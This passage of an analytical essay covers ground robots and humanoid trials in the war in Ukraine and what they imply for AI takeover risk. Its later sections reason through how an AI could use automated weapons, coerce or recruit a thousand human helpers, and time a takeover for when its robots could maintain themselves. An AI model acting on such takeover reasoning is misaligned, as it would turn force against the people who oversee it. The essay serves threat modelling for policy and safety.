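Repair is harder. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes a National Guard unit with its own workshop, where the same company of soldiers prepares the robots, plans the missions and carries them out. Robots come back with unexpected damage, and units modify new ones to suit the local terrain. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, advises the US Army to plan for maintenance from the start, because running ground robots under surveillance and jamming is much harder than online clips make it look.

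How much repair matters depends on how many robots survive long enough to need it. One brigade told a manufacturer in late 2025 that it was losing two to five ground robots a day. At that rate, a fleet of 50 would last between 10 and 25 days, and the brigade would depend more on factories than on mechanics. Korshak's brigade lost no robots in some weeks, so its machines lasted long enough to break down. To sustain itself, a force with heavy losses would need robots that could manufacture replacements, while a force with lighter losses would need robots that could do repairs.

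### Taking and holding ground

Robots have begun to take positions as well as supply them. According to the Lowy Institute, Ukraine made its first documented all-robot assault in December 2024, and in July 2025 a brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to a force of only drones and ground robots. One ground robot held a fighting position by itself for nearly a week.

In places, Ukraine holds 5 to 10 kilometres of the front with at most 12 fighters, or one person for every 400 to 800 metres, according to Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026). Drones, sensors, minefields and artillery support them. Ukraine began doing this partly because it was short of soldiers, and Livingstone describes the crews who control the machines as skeletal too.

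Keeping people out of an area is much easier than occupying a town. Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and buildings. According to RAND, infantry can climb, jump and wade through places that stop wheels and tracks. An occupying force also has to search rooms, open doors without wrecking the building, and tell residents from fighters. Drones could threaten a population, but a ruler who wanted its factories and power stations to keep running would need cooperation or a presence on the ground.

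### Trials of humanoids and other legged robots

Legs might solve part of the terrain problem, and walking is the physical skill robots have learned best. Most military ground robots still use wheels or tracks, which RAND attributes to mechanical simplicity, cost and the supply of spare parts. Companies already sell cheap four-legged robots for inspection, security and surveillance, according to Denain and Rivière, but small ones can't carry the few hundred kilograms that a wheeled supply robot can.

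In the best-documented humanoid trial, the US start-up Foundation Future Industries sent just two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in 2026 for tests in reconnaissance and non-combat supply work, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). The batteries ran down too soon, damp and dust got inside, and the robots couldn't carry heavy loads. The tests also showed that a field robot needs stronger joints and must be able to get up by itself after a fall.

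Most of those faults were in the hardware, which fits Lee's doubts about durability better than Cotra's suspicion that the main problem with humanoids is their AI, though two machines from one company are a very small sample. The company says the next version resists rain and dust, carries 91 kilograms and can learn a task from as few as 60 demonstrations. It plans to begin production in early 2027, but it ran short of cash in October 2026 and paid its staff late.

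None of this is battlefield use. Euronews' *Гуманоидные роботы могут выйти на поле боя уже в 2027* (2026) reports that humanoids could reach the battlefield in 2027, but this is a forecast by the company that sells them. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026) reports that the US military has also tried the robots and that outside experts doubt they are ready. Ukraine is interested in combat humanoids, but Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects simpler wheeled machines to win out for now because they are cheaper to make in large numbers.

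A humanoid would be most useful for the jobs that people still do where wheeled robots are in use, such as changing a damaged motor or unpacking a crate in a trench. Those jobs require dexterous hands, and the published accounts of the Phantom tests contain little information about what the robot's hands could do.

### Destroying things and staying in power

For AI takeover scenarios, the worrying part of this evidence is that destructive force could be automated before robots become dexterous. The aircraft already exist, and most of the people who direct them work at screens. A ruler who orders an attack today needs operators who will carry it out. If AGI replaced those operators, the ruler, or the AI itself, could attack without their consent. In *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, multipliercg argues that robots far short of an army could pose catastrophic risks, for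 instance by making targeted attacks on world leaders possible.

More reassuringly, such a force would soon run down without people. Ukraine's ground robots come from more than 200 manufacturers, which depend on mines, chip factories and power stations that all need workers. Cotra thinks an AI system would probably have to be self-sufficient before it could drive humanity extinct, since otherwise it would lose the people who keep it running. multipliercg draws the same conclusion about any lasting takeover.

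This dependence gives only limited protection. It would deter only an AI that wanted to survive and understood how much it relied on people, and it would not prevent a takeover that kept the workers alive and forced them to keep working. Factory workers could eventually disarm the force by refusing to work, but a force with large stocks could do a great deal of damage first.

The number of people it needs therefore matters a great deal. For ground robots alone, that number could fall to the hundreds or thousands, which Cotra thinks is low enough for coerced or willing people to fill the jobs. At four or five people per robot, a fleet of 10,000 ground robots would need about 45,000 people. If AGI did half the jobs, the fleet would still need about 22,500. If engineers then simplified loading and repair so that one person could look after ten robots, it would need only 1,000.

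Finding 1,000 helpers might not be difficult. As multipliercg notes, several people have already formed emotional bonds with AI systems and tried to carry out what they took to be the systems' wishes. However, 1,000 helpers would only keep existing robots running. Replacing the robots would require the whole industrial supply chain, which Lee thinks would take millions of helpers at least. A stockpiled force could therefore reach Cotra's danger zone long before a self-sufficient economy did.

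Lee also doubts that an AI that needed only a thousand people would need them for long. He argues that it could replace so few people with humanoids that broke down every week, as long as it kept repairing or replacing the machines. On that view, going from a thousand people to none would be a fairly small step, and most of the safety would come from AI needing far more people before that.

### One, five or twenty years of design delay

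The length of the design delay would affect which machines made up the force. Drone production gives a rough idea of how many machines could be built. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made 16 million drones in 2025, and on their trend output would reach about 30 million a year by the end of 2027. They think factories could make 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged.

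Suppose AGI arrived at the end of 2027 and caused such a surge, with output growing steadily to 150 million drones a year by the end of 2030 and then staying level. The table compares the number of drones made in the three years before AGI with the number made between AGI and the first good design for a dexterous robot.

| Design delay | Made in the three years before AGI | Made during the delay | Share made before AGI |
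|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63 million | 40 million | 61% |
| 5 years | 63 million | 524 million | 11% |
| 20 years | 63 million | About 2.8 billion | 2% |

Most of these would be civilian drones, and many would break or crash before the delay ended. The figures are only a guide to how quickly new machines would outnumber old ones.

If the delay were one year, the machines that armies already owned would matter most. AGI could operate them better, but factories would have had little time to add to them, so safeguards on who can command existing weapons would be especially important. An AI that wanted lasting control would also have a good reason to wait, because factories could soon build robots able to maintain it. If it acted early, stored machines might last long enough. If a tenth of the working machines failed each year, 90% would still work after one year, 59% after five and 12% after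 twenty.

After five years, about nine in ten drones would have been built after AGI, but people would still have to make and maintain them. This could be dangerous, because AI would control an enormous capacity for destruction years before the force could sustain itself. Workers at drone factories and their suppliers would have more power than soldiers to stop the force. Governments that wanted to limit the danger would need to watch new production as well as existing stocks.

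Over twenty years, machines built before AGI would hardly matter. Governments would have much longer to agree on limits, and if an AI turned on its workers early, its stockpile would not last. But engineers would also have twenty years to make machines easier to load and maintain. The force might become able to supply and repair itself with clumsy robots long before anyone built a hand as good as a person's.
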